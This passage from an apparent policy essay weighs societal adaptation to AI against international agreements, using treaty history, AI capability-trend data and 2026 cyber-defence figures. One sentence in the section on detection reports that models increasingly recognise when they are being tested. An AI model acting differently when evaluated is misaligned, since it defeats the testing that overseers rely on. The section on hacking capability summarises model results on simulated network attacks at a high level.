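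Much of the successful adaptation was compulsory. Owners of boilers had to have them tested, and drivers had to pass a test, stay sober and wear a seat belt. The penalties could be severe. In *United States v. Farnham* (1853), a federal court in New York held that a prosecutor could seek to convict a steamboat captain of manslaughter without showing that he had been careless himself, because he was responsible for his officers' work. Bernardi and colleagues count such laws as adaptation, so the history supports adaptation as they define it, but it gives much less support to the idea that people will adapt well if governments leave them alone.

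Some of the measures went beyond adaptation and limited the technology itself. The 1852 Act capped boiler pressure, and a ban on leaded petrol takes the product away from everyone. Within a country, then, there is little contrast between adapting to a technology and binding people to limits on it. Successful societies did both, often in the same law. But these rules differ from the AI restrictions that Narayanan and Kapoor find most objectionable, because governments usually imposed them after the technology had demonstrably hurt people.

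When Alabama's inspectors could not reach boats from other states, Congress could make a law for all of them, but no body can do this for the world's AI developers. Some AI harms do not require a common law. A country can protect its own citizens from fraud, much as it can protect them from lead. But if a model built in one country can endanger people in another, a national rule has the same weakness as Alabama's, and governments need some form of joint limit, as they did for ozone-depleting chemicals and nuclear weapons.

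### Does the record carry over to AI?

Fraud, fake images and routine cyberattacks meet the conditions well because they are frequent and survivable, and victims usually know that something has gone wrong. Societies will probably handle these harms much as they handled car crashes, with much avoidable damage along the way. Gradual loss of human influence looks more like lead and the handloom combined, because it would be hard to see in any single event and the people losing out could also be losing the power to object. States racing to build superintelligence, like the tribes of New Zealand, have no higher authority over them. Loss of control might not be survivable, in which case nobody could learn from it. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* also warns that AI is spreading faster and into more areas of life than earlier technologies did.

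A more basic problem with arguing from the past is survivorship bias. Only societies that survived can look back on their history, so their records contain no technology that destroyed them. Suppose that each of 20 powerful technologies had a 10% chance of ending civilisation. Only about 12% of civilisations would survive all 20, but historians in each of them would find an unbroken record of success. They might conclude that civilisations always adapt, even though the next technology would also have a 10% chance of ending theirs. The absence of a past catastrophe on that scale is therefore weak evidence that none is coming.

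The bias is smaller for lesser disasters, because people survive to record them. If new technologies often came close to ending civilisation, history should contain many disasters that killed, say, a tenth of humanity, but technology has caused very few. This record is somewhat reassuring about familiar kinds of technology, but much less so about one that could do unprecedented damage the first time something went wrong.

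A milder form of the bias affects every story of successful adaptation. The descendants of people who gained from factories can call the industrial revolution a success, and few handloom weavers left an account of it. People also tend to forget technologies that governments banned or companies abandoned, so the ones still in use look safer as a group than new technologies are.

### Choosing the comparison

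Even with an unbiased record, forecasters would have to choose which past cases to compare with AI. This is the reference-class problem. A forecaster who compares AI to electricity and the car will expect a long, bumpy but successful adjustment, while one who compares it to muskets will expect whoever gets it first to overpower the rest, at least for a time. AI resembles both groups in some ways, and the historical record is not enough to determine which resemblance matters more.

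In early industrial Britain, the first spinning machines put some people out of work, but the growth of weaving soon absorbed them, and many economists wrongly concluded that machinery would always be as painless. David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he published a new chapter withdrawing that view, and Acemoglu and Johnson think the collapse of the weavers' wages probably helped to change his mind. The evidence for his earlier view had come from machines that were not typical. MIT's Stone Center (2026) now uses the episode as a lesson for AI.

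*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that the dispute over whether AI will transform society rests largely on competing theories of how technology develops over the long run, and that technical knowledge of AI cannot settle which theory is right. The inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks technological progress is exponential. In his view, each technology eventually slows down, but a new one takes over, so overall progress keeps accelerating. The forecaster Theodore Modis thinks everything that competes for resources has a limit, and that progress as a whole follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off.

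The two curves are almost impossible to tell apart early on. The usual formula for an S-curve is

*y* = *L* / (1 + *e*^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀))),

where *L* is the ceiling, *k* sets the speed and *t*₀ is the moment when growth is halfway to the ceiling. Long before *t*₀ the 1 hardly matters, and the formula is nearly the same as the exponential *Le*^(*k*(*t* − *t*₀)). When growth has reached 5% of the ceiling, the S-curve is only 5% below the exponential, which is less than the error in most historical data. At the halfway point it is 50% below. By then the difference is obvious, but a society that needed decades to prepare would have found out too late.

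Forecasters have been wrong both in predicting that growth would keep accelerating and in predicting that it would level off. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had begun by extrapolating from the growth of coal output, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population, though he warned that this number was only notional. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92% and still rising.

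Fisher and Severini place the heavier burden of proof on people who expect AI to transform society, since that expectation assumes that past trends will continue for a long time. They also worry that such people may help to bring the transformation about, because states and companies that consider it inevitable will race to be first. But predicting that society will adapt to AI because it has always adapted is also extrapolation. Fisher and Severini also go too far in treating the dispute as mainly philosophical, because new evidence can count against a curve, as it did against Modis's. It is better to ask whether a particular AI harm is survivable, visible and traceable than to ask which old technology AI most resembles, because people can at least look for evidence on each point.

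### When past alarms were wrong

Supporters of adaptation can fairly reply that people have often predicted disaster from new technology and been wrong. People can also become more alarmed as a danger shrinks. Langlois and colleagues mention that in the 1980s the American public thought flying was getting more dangerous when it was getting safer. Advocates of a costly AI treaty should therefore have to explain why their warning is different.

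Past false alarms are a weaker reason to dismiss new warnings than they seem. Some warnings look wrong only because people acted on them. If Congress had passed an effective steamboat law in 1838, the explosions of the following years might never have happened, and the law's supporters might have looked like alarmists. Confident reassurances have also been wrong, including those about lead in 1926. False alarms justify some doubt about the average warning, but they don't show which warnings to ignore. English workers attacked spinning machines in 1779 because they feared for their livelihoods, and the growth of weaving soon gave most of them other work. Forty years later, handloom weavers rightly made much the same complaint about power looms.

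## How well binding agreements have restrained past technologies

The societies that adapted best to boilers and cars had a national government that could make everyone follow the same rules. States that want to restrain one another have to rely on treaties, which have a mixed record. The largest review of that record, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), found 224 studies that measured the effects of a treaty between three or more countries. Of these, 82 were good enough to combine statistically.

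Treaties on trade and finance consistently did what they were meant to do, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, their summary for policymakers, that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with an increase in child labour, while the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which was not about children, was associated with a decrease. They suspect that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and expect few consequences for ignoring them.

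Outside trade and finance, the only design choice associated with better results was enforcement, meaning that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement, perhaps because a country can respond to a broken promise on tariffs by raising its own tariffs. He added that treaties among fewer than about five countries seemed to achieve more than very large ones.

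The treaties' effects were largest around the time of signing. Ratification had much smaller effects and entry into force had none, according to Hoffman's own account in *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, published by Democracy Without Borders. These results challenge the view that treaties work largely through legal force. Hoffman and his co-authors infer that they work mainly through persuasion and social pressure. Alternatively, governments may change their conduct first and ratify later, since a legislature more readily approves a promise that the country already keeps.

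The review is good evidence that a typical treaty without enforcement achieves little, but weaker evidence about any particular arms agreement. It left out two-party treaties, which include most of the nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, and a treaty can have an effect that nobody has measured. The finding about enforcement is also only a correlation, and states may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply.

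### Why high compliance may mean little

States comply with most of their treaties. In the early 1990s, a group of scholars found this encouraging because it had happened with hardly any punishment. They thought most breaches came from vague wording, a shortage of money or staff, or events outside a government's control, and that talks and practical help would fix them better than sanctions.

States choose which treaties to sign and may comply because they promised little, so high compliance alone doesn't show that a treaty restrained them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made this argument in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996). They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. She goes to concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and in a district that has cut none. The orchestras make equally few mistakes,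 so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has overlooked that an orchestra that rehearses less will choose easier music.

Downs and colleagues define the "depth" of a treaty as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrate the link between depth and punishment with two countries that each charge tariffs of 100%. Both would gain from a joint cut, but each is tempted to raise its own tariff again, and the only penalty is that the other does the same for a while. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a cut of 5%. A cut of about 37% requires permanent punishment, and no deeper cut is sustainable, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal.

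During the Cold War, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced an interim agreement in 1972 that froze the number of land-based missile launchers, but the United States was building none at the time and the Soviet Union could finish the ones it had started. SALT II, signed in 1979, left room for nuclear weapons to increase by 50% to 70%. Later treaties went further. The START agreement of 1991 cut the warheads it covered by about 40% without strong enforcement, but the Soviet Union was falling apart and might have cut them anyway.

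We therefore need to know both whether states kept a treaty and what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe the latter, though historians can make a reasonable guess in some cases. The five cases below vary a good deal in how reasonable that guess is.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals for controlling such weapons between July 1944 and June 1946. The American proposal grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, which recommended that an international Atomic Development Authority own all fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that makes a bomb explode. According to a history from Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant, the report held that inspectors could not control the bomb by policing national programmes. It also called for the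 authority to be at the forefront of nuclear science because, as Los Alamos National Laboratory explains, an agency that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise a new threat.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added penalties for violations and insisted that no country could veto them. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviet Union wanted to keep its veto and to have the bombs abolished before any authority was set up, arguing that the talks could not be fair while one side had a monopoly. The Americans refused to give up their bombs before controls were in place, because their army was shrinking and they saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe. When the plan came to a vote on 31 December 1946, the Soviet Union abstained, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information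 office. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The Baruch Plan was never adopted, and it would probably have changed little if it had been. Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for the Soviet side, was certain forty years later that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and that he expected Truman to keep his. If Stalin had signed, he might well have continued the programme in secret. The plan depended on finding hidden plants, which would have been hard in a country that foreigners could barely enter.

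### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them. Those five promised to work towards disarmament and to help other members with peaceful nuclear technology, and the other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. Many of these other members thought this unfair, and Argentina complained of "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*.

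The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). For years the inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared. Iraq, a member since 1969, took advantage of this and was close to building a bomb before the Gulf War of 1991. The agency later gained wider powers, but only in countries that agree to them.

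In March 1963 President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. They are the original five, India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea, which left it. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and then joined the treaty. Comparing today's total with Kennedy's number makes the treaty look more effective than it was, though, because he was warning of a danger and had every reason to choose a high figure.

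Compliance figures mislead, and better evidence is hard to get, because governments that want a bomb hide it, so outsiders cannot tell which members the treaty restrained. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the American think tank CSIS, explains that some members never wanted a bomb and gave up nothing by joining. Others wanted one but joined under pressure, and inspectors and the threat of sanctions then held them back. In others, a new government may have regretted joining but found leaving too conspicuous.

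Of 13 statistical studies, six found that membership in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was associated with less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no clear link. Fuhrmann and Lupu made the most careful attempt, comparing members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, against 1.14% for a member. A hidden difference between the two groups would have to be quite large to reverse that result, but it cannot be ruled out because the data leave out secret ambitions.

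No country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and its safeguards, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. But North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, using plutonium from reactor fuel it had irradiated while still a member. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. North Korea has kept its weapons despite this and years of sanctions.

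Without the NPT there would probably be more nuclear states, though perhaps not 25. Other factors also limited their number. Germany, Japan and South Korea had American protection, which gave them less need for bombs of their own, and building a bomb was expensive and slow.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapon. Members may not develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins except in the types and amounts that peaceful work justifies. The convention does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

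The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to do civilian research. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people nearby. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a violation but could not prove it until a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted it in 1992.

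Inspectors might not have caught the programme, because a vaccine factory uses much the same equipment as a weapons factory and a small laboratory is easy to hide. In the 1990s members worked on a protocol to add inspections. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss determined cheats while exposing American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

Most countries would probably have had no biological weapons even without the convention, because generals thought them unreliable. The United States had renounced its own in 1969, before the convention existed, so its compliance was close to the kind Downs and colleagues describe, in which a treaty asks for little change. The one party known to have had a large programme and wanted to keep it did keep it. The convention may still have discouraged others by making such weapons shameful, and it gave later rules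 a foundation. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the convention and a Security Council resolution already provide a legal basis for requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, although states would struggle to agree on new duties at present.

### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers used to put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. These gases drift upwards and damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits on CFCs, but the Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of the main ones by the end of the century. Later amendments turned this into a complete phase-out and gave poorer countries more time.

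Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report their own production and use of CFCs. These reports are easier to check because a few chemical companies made most of the CFCs and scientists can measure the gases in the air without permission. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years although declared production was close to zero. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

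The Montreal Protocol also discouraged countries from staying out by barring members from trading in CFCs with non-members. A country that refused to join would lose most of its suppliers and customers. From 1991, a fund paid developing countries the extra cost of replacing CFCs. Substitutes were available or being developed for most uses, and the companies that made CFCs expected to sell those too.

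Members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out about 99% of the substances it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

Downs and colleagues doubted in 1996 that the Montreal Protocol had done much to restrain emissions. They pointed out that most of the cuts had come before it was ratified, and quoted the economists Murdoch and Sandler, who thought that it had merely written down reductions "polluters were voluntarily prepared to accomplish". By contrast, a simulation published in 2009 by the NASA scientist Paul Newman and colleagues projected that about two thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065 if nobody had regulated CFCs. But the simulation assumes that production would have grown by 3% every year, which the doubters would dispute.

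Both views are probably too extreme. The doubters have a good case about the first round of cuts in rich countries, some of which had already banned CFCs in spray cans. Their case is weaker for the full phase-out and weakest for developing countries, where demand for refrigerators was growing fast and CFCs were the cheap option. Without the protocol, CFC use would probably have fallen in rich countries without ending, and risen elsewhere.

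### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning fleets of battleships that they could hardly afford. In 1922 these three, France and Italy agreed to stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years, with a few exceptions, and to scrap many of the ones they had. They fixed the size of their battle fleets in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75 for the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or have guns larger than 16 inches.

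Countries that agreed to limit their battleships did not inspect one another. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains that inspections were unnecessary because battleships were enormous, took years to build and were usually built in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. The British Admiralty expected to hear about any new battleship before long from one source or another, which left plenty of time to respond.

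Spies could count ships but could not determine their weight. Downs and colleagues report that two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons when the treaty allowed 33,000, and that an Italian and a Japanese cruiser were each about 20% heavier than announced. They also mention the *Yamato*, a Japanese battleship almost twice its announced weight, but Japan only began building it in 1937, after the limits had lapsed. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from doing much about those it knew of. The Admiralty was fairly relaxed about overweight ships because a large excess would have been easy to spot.

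Navies shifted their competition to what the treaty did not limit. It capped the size of each cruiser at 10,000 tons but not the number of cruisers, so navies built many of almost exactly that size. They also spent more on submarines and aircraft. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. By then many Japanese officers resented the smaller share their navy had accepted. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits ended two years later.

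Without the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the three largest navies would probably have finished at least some of the battleships they had planned, though the US Congress was already reluctant to pay for the American ones. The treaty saved a lot of money for more than a decade, but it did not prevent the war in the Pacific.

### Why arms control is rare

The five powers agreed on battleships but never on armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman approach this by asking why arms deals are rare when both rivals in an arms race would usually be better off with one. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, is incomplete, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

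Inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying with an agreement. Someone who visits a base to look for banned missiles also sees where the fuel is and how many guards there are. Openness that would convince a rival of a state's compliance may therefore also help the rival attack it.

Their model has two states, one of which might arm in secret while the other watches. In each period, an attempt to arm succeeds with probability *λ*, and everyone then knows about it. If it has not yet succeeded, the watching state detects it with probability *τ*. Let *S* be the most that the deal can offer as a reward for compliance, *G* the gain from having the new weapon and *k* the cost of trying. If we ignore the discount on future gains, the state will keep the deal when

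(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

As in the simpler model of the AI race, the expected loss from cheating must be at least as large as the expected gain. With illustrative values of 0.1 for *λ*, 10 for *S* and 1 for *k*, the monitoring state must detect at least a third of attempts if the weapon's value, *G*, is 50, and about 89% if *G* is 100.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement, and they add a maximum, the security requirement. Above that maximum, the watching state learns so much that it would rather attack or start an arms race than stick to the deal. If the maximum is 60%, a deal on the weaker weapon can work with monitoring between 33% and 60%, but a deal on the stronger one is impossible, even if both governments sincerely want it.

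Limits on battleships avoided this problem because spies alone could provide the minimum monitoring required. Spies were not enough for armies and air forces, because conscripts can become soldiers and airliners can become bombers at short notice. Inspectors could have kept track of them, as they had in defeated Germany. But Britain refused inspections because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low and it did not want France to find out that it could not keep its promise of protection.

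Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors until shortly before the 2003 invasion. The office that had hidden the programmes was also in charge of Saddam Hussein's bodyguards, and his palaces were large enough to conceal a laboratory. Inspectors therefore had good reason to visit both, but Saddam had good reason to keep them out, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials mostly concluded from the obstruction that he had something to hide.

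States can sometimes redesign the checks so that they reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed to ban medium-range nuclear missiles and to inspect any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and the Americans eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal either. The treaty the two countries signed in 1987 let inspectors watch one missile factory on each side, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of the permitted ones. SALT avoided the problem differently, because satellites could already count missile silos.

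The theory explains these cases well, though Coe and Vaynman chose them. It also implies that if inspections revealed only cheating, rivals could always find a workable deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. That is hard to believe, because it treats each government as a single rational decision-maker, and governments have factions. In the 1980s Soviet leaders dropped their objection to inspections partly because they decided that their own generals were hiding incompetence. Vaynman has since argued in a book that political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader, can make an agreement possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

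### Which features went with success

The table compares the five cases on the features that seem most likely to matter. Several entries are judgements that a historian could dispute.

| | Few producers | Breaches visible from outside | Cheap substitute | Shared fear | Penalty for breach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Yes | No, at least in the Soviet Union | No | Weaker than distrust | Strong, with no veto | Never agreed |
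| NPT | Fairly few | Partly | Partly, through nuclear power and alliances | Yes | Sanctions or force, case by case | Mostly held |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | No | Little demand for the weapons | Some | Weak | Soviet Union broke it in secret |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes, in the air | Yes | Yes | Loss of trade | Held |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Yes | Yes, for large ships | No | Fear of the cost | Only that the others would rearm | Held for 14 years |

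Of the factors that might explain an agreement's success, visibility has the strongest support. The two agreements whose breaches outsiders could see did well while they lasted, and the one with the least visible activity did worst. The table covers few cases, but Coe and Vaynman also give a reason why visibility should matter. Seeing a breach is not enough, though. *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, from the American nuclear security organisation NTI, also lists how early the other parties find out and how they respond as factors in an agreement's viability. Western governments had strong suspicions after Sverdlovsk, but the Soviet programme continued for another decade.

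Agreements are easier to reach and monitor when a technology has few producers, but the Baruch Plan failed even though only two countries really mattered. A cheap substitute makes compliance easy but also makes the treaty shallower in Downs and colleagues' sense, because countries might have switched without it. The Montreal Protocol's success is therefore less encouraging for technologies with no good replacement, and frontier AI has none so far.

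Fear seems to help produce agreements most soon after an alarming event. Scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, two years before the Montreal Protocol, and the NPT came six years after the Cuban missile crisis. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, find the same pattern in the international rules on nuclear safety that followed the Chernobyl disaster and the tougher rules for banks that followed the 2007–08 financial crisis. They add that a crisis produces better rules when institutions and monitoring are already in place. This pattern is worrying if the first disaster could be very large.

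The evidence on penalties is mixed. Hoffman and colleagues found that enforcement was the only design choice that helped, and the trade ban probably contributed a lot to the Montreal Protocol's success. But the naval treaty held for 14 years with no formal penalty, and Baruch's insistence on penalties that could not be vetoed helped defeat his plan. Strict penalties may make a treaty more effective once it exists but also make states less likely to agree to one. A study of existing treaties can measure only the first effect.

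Five cases are too few to prove much. With five features to compare, several explanations fit equally well, and a different set of cases could suggest something else. These are also famous cases, and treaties become famous by succeeding or failing memorably, so they may not be typical. For instance, rivals have also reached arms agreements in tense times, according to a War on the Rocks article that looks at a broader range of them, though these five cases might suggest that agreements need a friendly climate. The cases are more useful as counterexamples. The naval treaty shows that rivals can limit a major weapon without inspectors, and the Soviet programme shows that a great power can break a ban for about twenty years without serious penalty.

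## Whether adaptation can keep pace with AI

Agreements take years to negotiate and some fail, so a lot depends on whether societies can adapt as fast as AI improves. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, thinks societies have become better at adapting, even relative to the pace of change. In The Roots of Progress' *Do we get better or worse at adapting to change?*, he disputes the common worry that technology speeds up while institutions stay as slow as ever.

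### Crawford's argument

Crawford compares older shocks with newer ones. The printing press contributed to more than a century of religious war in Europe, while the internet, about 30 years in, has caused much milder turmoil. Potato blight in the 1840s killed a million people in Ireland and drove another million abroad, and he asks whether any modern event has reduced a developed country's population by as large a share. He thinks the world was far better able to respond to COVID in 2020 than to influenza in 1918. White phosphorus, which match-makers used from 1830, rotted factory workers' jaws, but most bans came in 1912 or later. Radium paint did similar damage from about 1914, and manufacturers stopped using it within 56 years.

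He attributes the improvement to better detection and better response. Scientists now monitor much of the world, and they noticed the thinning of the ozone layer before it did widespread harm. News travels instantly, and modern factories and transport can get supplies almost anywhere.

Crawford admits that he chose his examples off the top of his head, without a full survey, and may have picked cases that suit his argument. Leaded petrol does not suit it. It went on sale about nine years after radium paint, and the United States took 73 years to ban it for road vehicles. The ozone layer is also an awkward example for people who want to rely on adaptation, because scientists detected the danger early but governments removed it with a binding treaty.

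Even if societies are adapting to new technology faster, the improvement may be too slow to keep pace with AI. Between phosphorus and radium, the response time fell by about a third. Crawford accepts that technology could soon outpace adaptation, though he would regard that as the reversal of a long trend.

Detection may also work less well for AI than for chemicals. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. Testing has also become harder, because models recognise more often that they are being tested.

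### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of how fast AI is advancing comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that METR expects a model to complete half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 131 days since 2023. The figure was 165 days with METR's older set of tasks, so the choice of tasks makes a large difference.

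METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures and finding the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This requires tasks long enough for the model to fail. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are tidier than most real work and suit someone new to a project. A 16-hour horizon therefore does not mean a model can do any two days of a professional's job.

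The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes a similar measurement for hacking but requires an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI did not know whether these results marked a new trend or a one-off jump.

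The two estimates differ enough to matter to anyone planning a defence. Over two years, the tasks become 8 times as long if the doubling time is 8 months, and about 34 times as long if it is 4.7 months.

AISI caps how much text a model can process per task, so its figures understate what the model could do with a higher cap. But only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. In separate tests, a later version of Mythos completed simulated attacks on two company networks, one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. Nobody was defending those networks, and the model started with access to them.

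Attackers also need to get hold of such a model. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. An earlier estimate of its own was three months. The lag varies by skill, and was about seven months on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Attempting a long simulated attack cost about $1.19 with one of the open models and roughly $85 with the closed models it was compared with.

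The gap may be wider after a sudden jump in capability. In July, a joint assessment by the British and American institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was much worse at hacking than the newest closed models. Mythos had by then been available to its partners for more than three months.

### How fast institutions change

Companies have been slow to reorganise around AI. An opinion piece in The National cites a Stanford survey in which 88% of organisations used AI in at least one business function in 2025, but in almost every function, under 10% used AI agents. It also cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis estimating that people used generative AI for 5.7% of working hours in August 2025. The piece argues that slower development of frontier AI would give companies time to catch up. Being slow to reorganise can also delay companies' defences.

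Public defences can take longer still. Britain published plans for an online safety law in April 2019, passed it in October 2023 and brought its duties on illegal content into force in March 2025. The American government issued voluntary guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA in 2010 and was still revising its rules in 2025. The US Department of Veterans Affairs signed a contract in 2018 to replace its hospitals' medical records software, and in 2025 it expected to finish in 2031 at the earliest. Governments sometimes act faster. Parliament passed Britain's emergency coronavirus law in under a week in March 2020, after the danger had become obvious.

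### A formula for exposed time

A simple formula shows how these speeds combine:

*exposed time* = *D* − *W* − *B*

*D* is the time needed to build a defence, *W* is the warning time before the capability first appears, and *B* is the adaptation buffer that follows. If *D* is less than *W* + *B*, the defence is ready in time and the exposed time is zero.

Suppose a defence takes 24 months to build, people have 6 months' warning and the buffer is 4 months. Society is then exposed for 24 − 6 − 4 = 14 months. If states agree on a slowdown that delays the capability by 12 months, the warning grows to 18 months and the exposure falls to 2 months.

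The second result holds only if the warning identifies the right danger, the defence works when it is finished, the slowdown delays everyone who could build the capability, and the buffer stays the same afterwards. Above all, people have to use the time. The table shows what happens when two of these assumptions fail.

| Case | Useful warning | Useful buffer | Exposed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 6 months | 4 months | 14 months |
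| 12-month slowdown that binds everyone | 18 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| The same slowdown, but defenders waste half of the time | 9 months | 2 months | 13 months |
| 12-month slowdown that binds only the leading developer | 10 months | None | 14 months |

In the third case, a year's slowdown leaves society hardly better off than if there had been no slowdown and it had used all the time it had. In the last case, an open-weight developer four months behind the leader keeps going and releases the capability on the original date, so the pause gains defenders nothing. In practice it might gain them a little, because developers who trail the leader often learn from its models.

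The formula also treats a defence as useless until it is finished, which is too pessimistic for most defences. A programme to secure 1,000 hospitals, for example, protects the first hospital long before the last. But the formula still shows which defences are most at risk of being late. If the buffer is 4 to 7 months, a repair that takes two weeks will usually be ready in time, while new hospital software will be ready only if somebody started on it years earlier.

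### Cyber defence in 2026

Cybersecurity gave adaptation an unusually good chance in 2026. Some security specialists saw the danger coming and had been talking about a "Vulnpocalypse" for months before Mythos, according to Hendrix and Faler's *Bugmageddon?* (2026). Software companies can send a fix around the world in hours. Defenders also got the strongest model first through Project Glasswing, which began with about 50 partners in April and added about 150 organisations in June, as Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports.

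Anthropic could restrict only its own model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to customers on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. GPT-5.5 completed one of AISI's two simulated network attacks in 3 of 10 attempts. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, OpenAI could still monitor and block its users, but the release shows how little time one company can gain by holding back alone.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

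Progress was much slower for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. The company publishes later figures on a public dashboard. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records those for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

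| Flaws in open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
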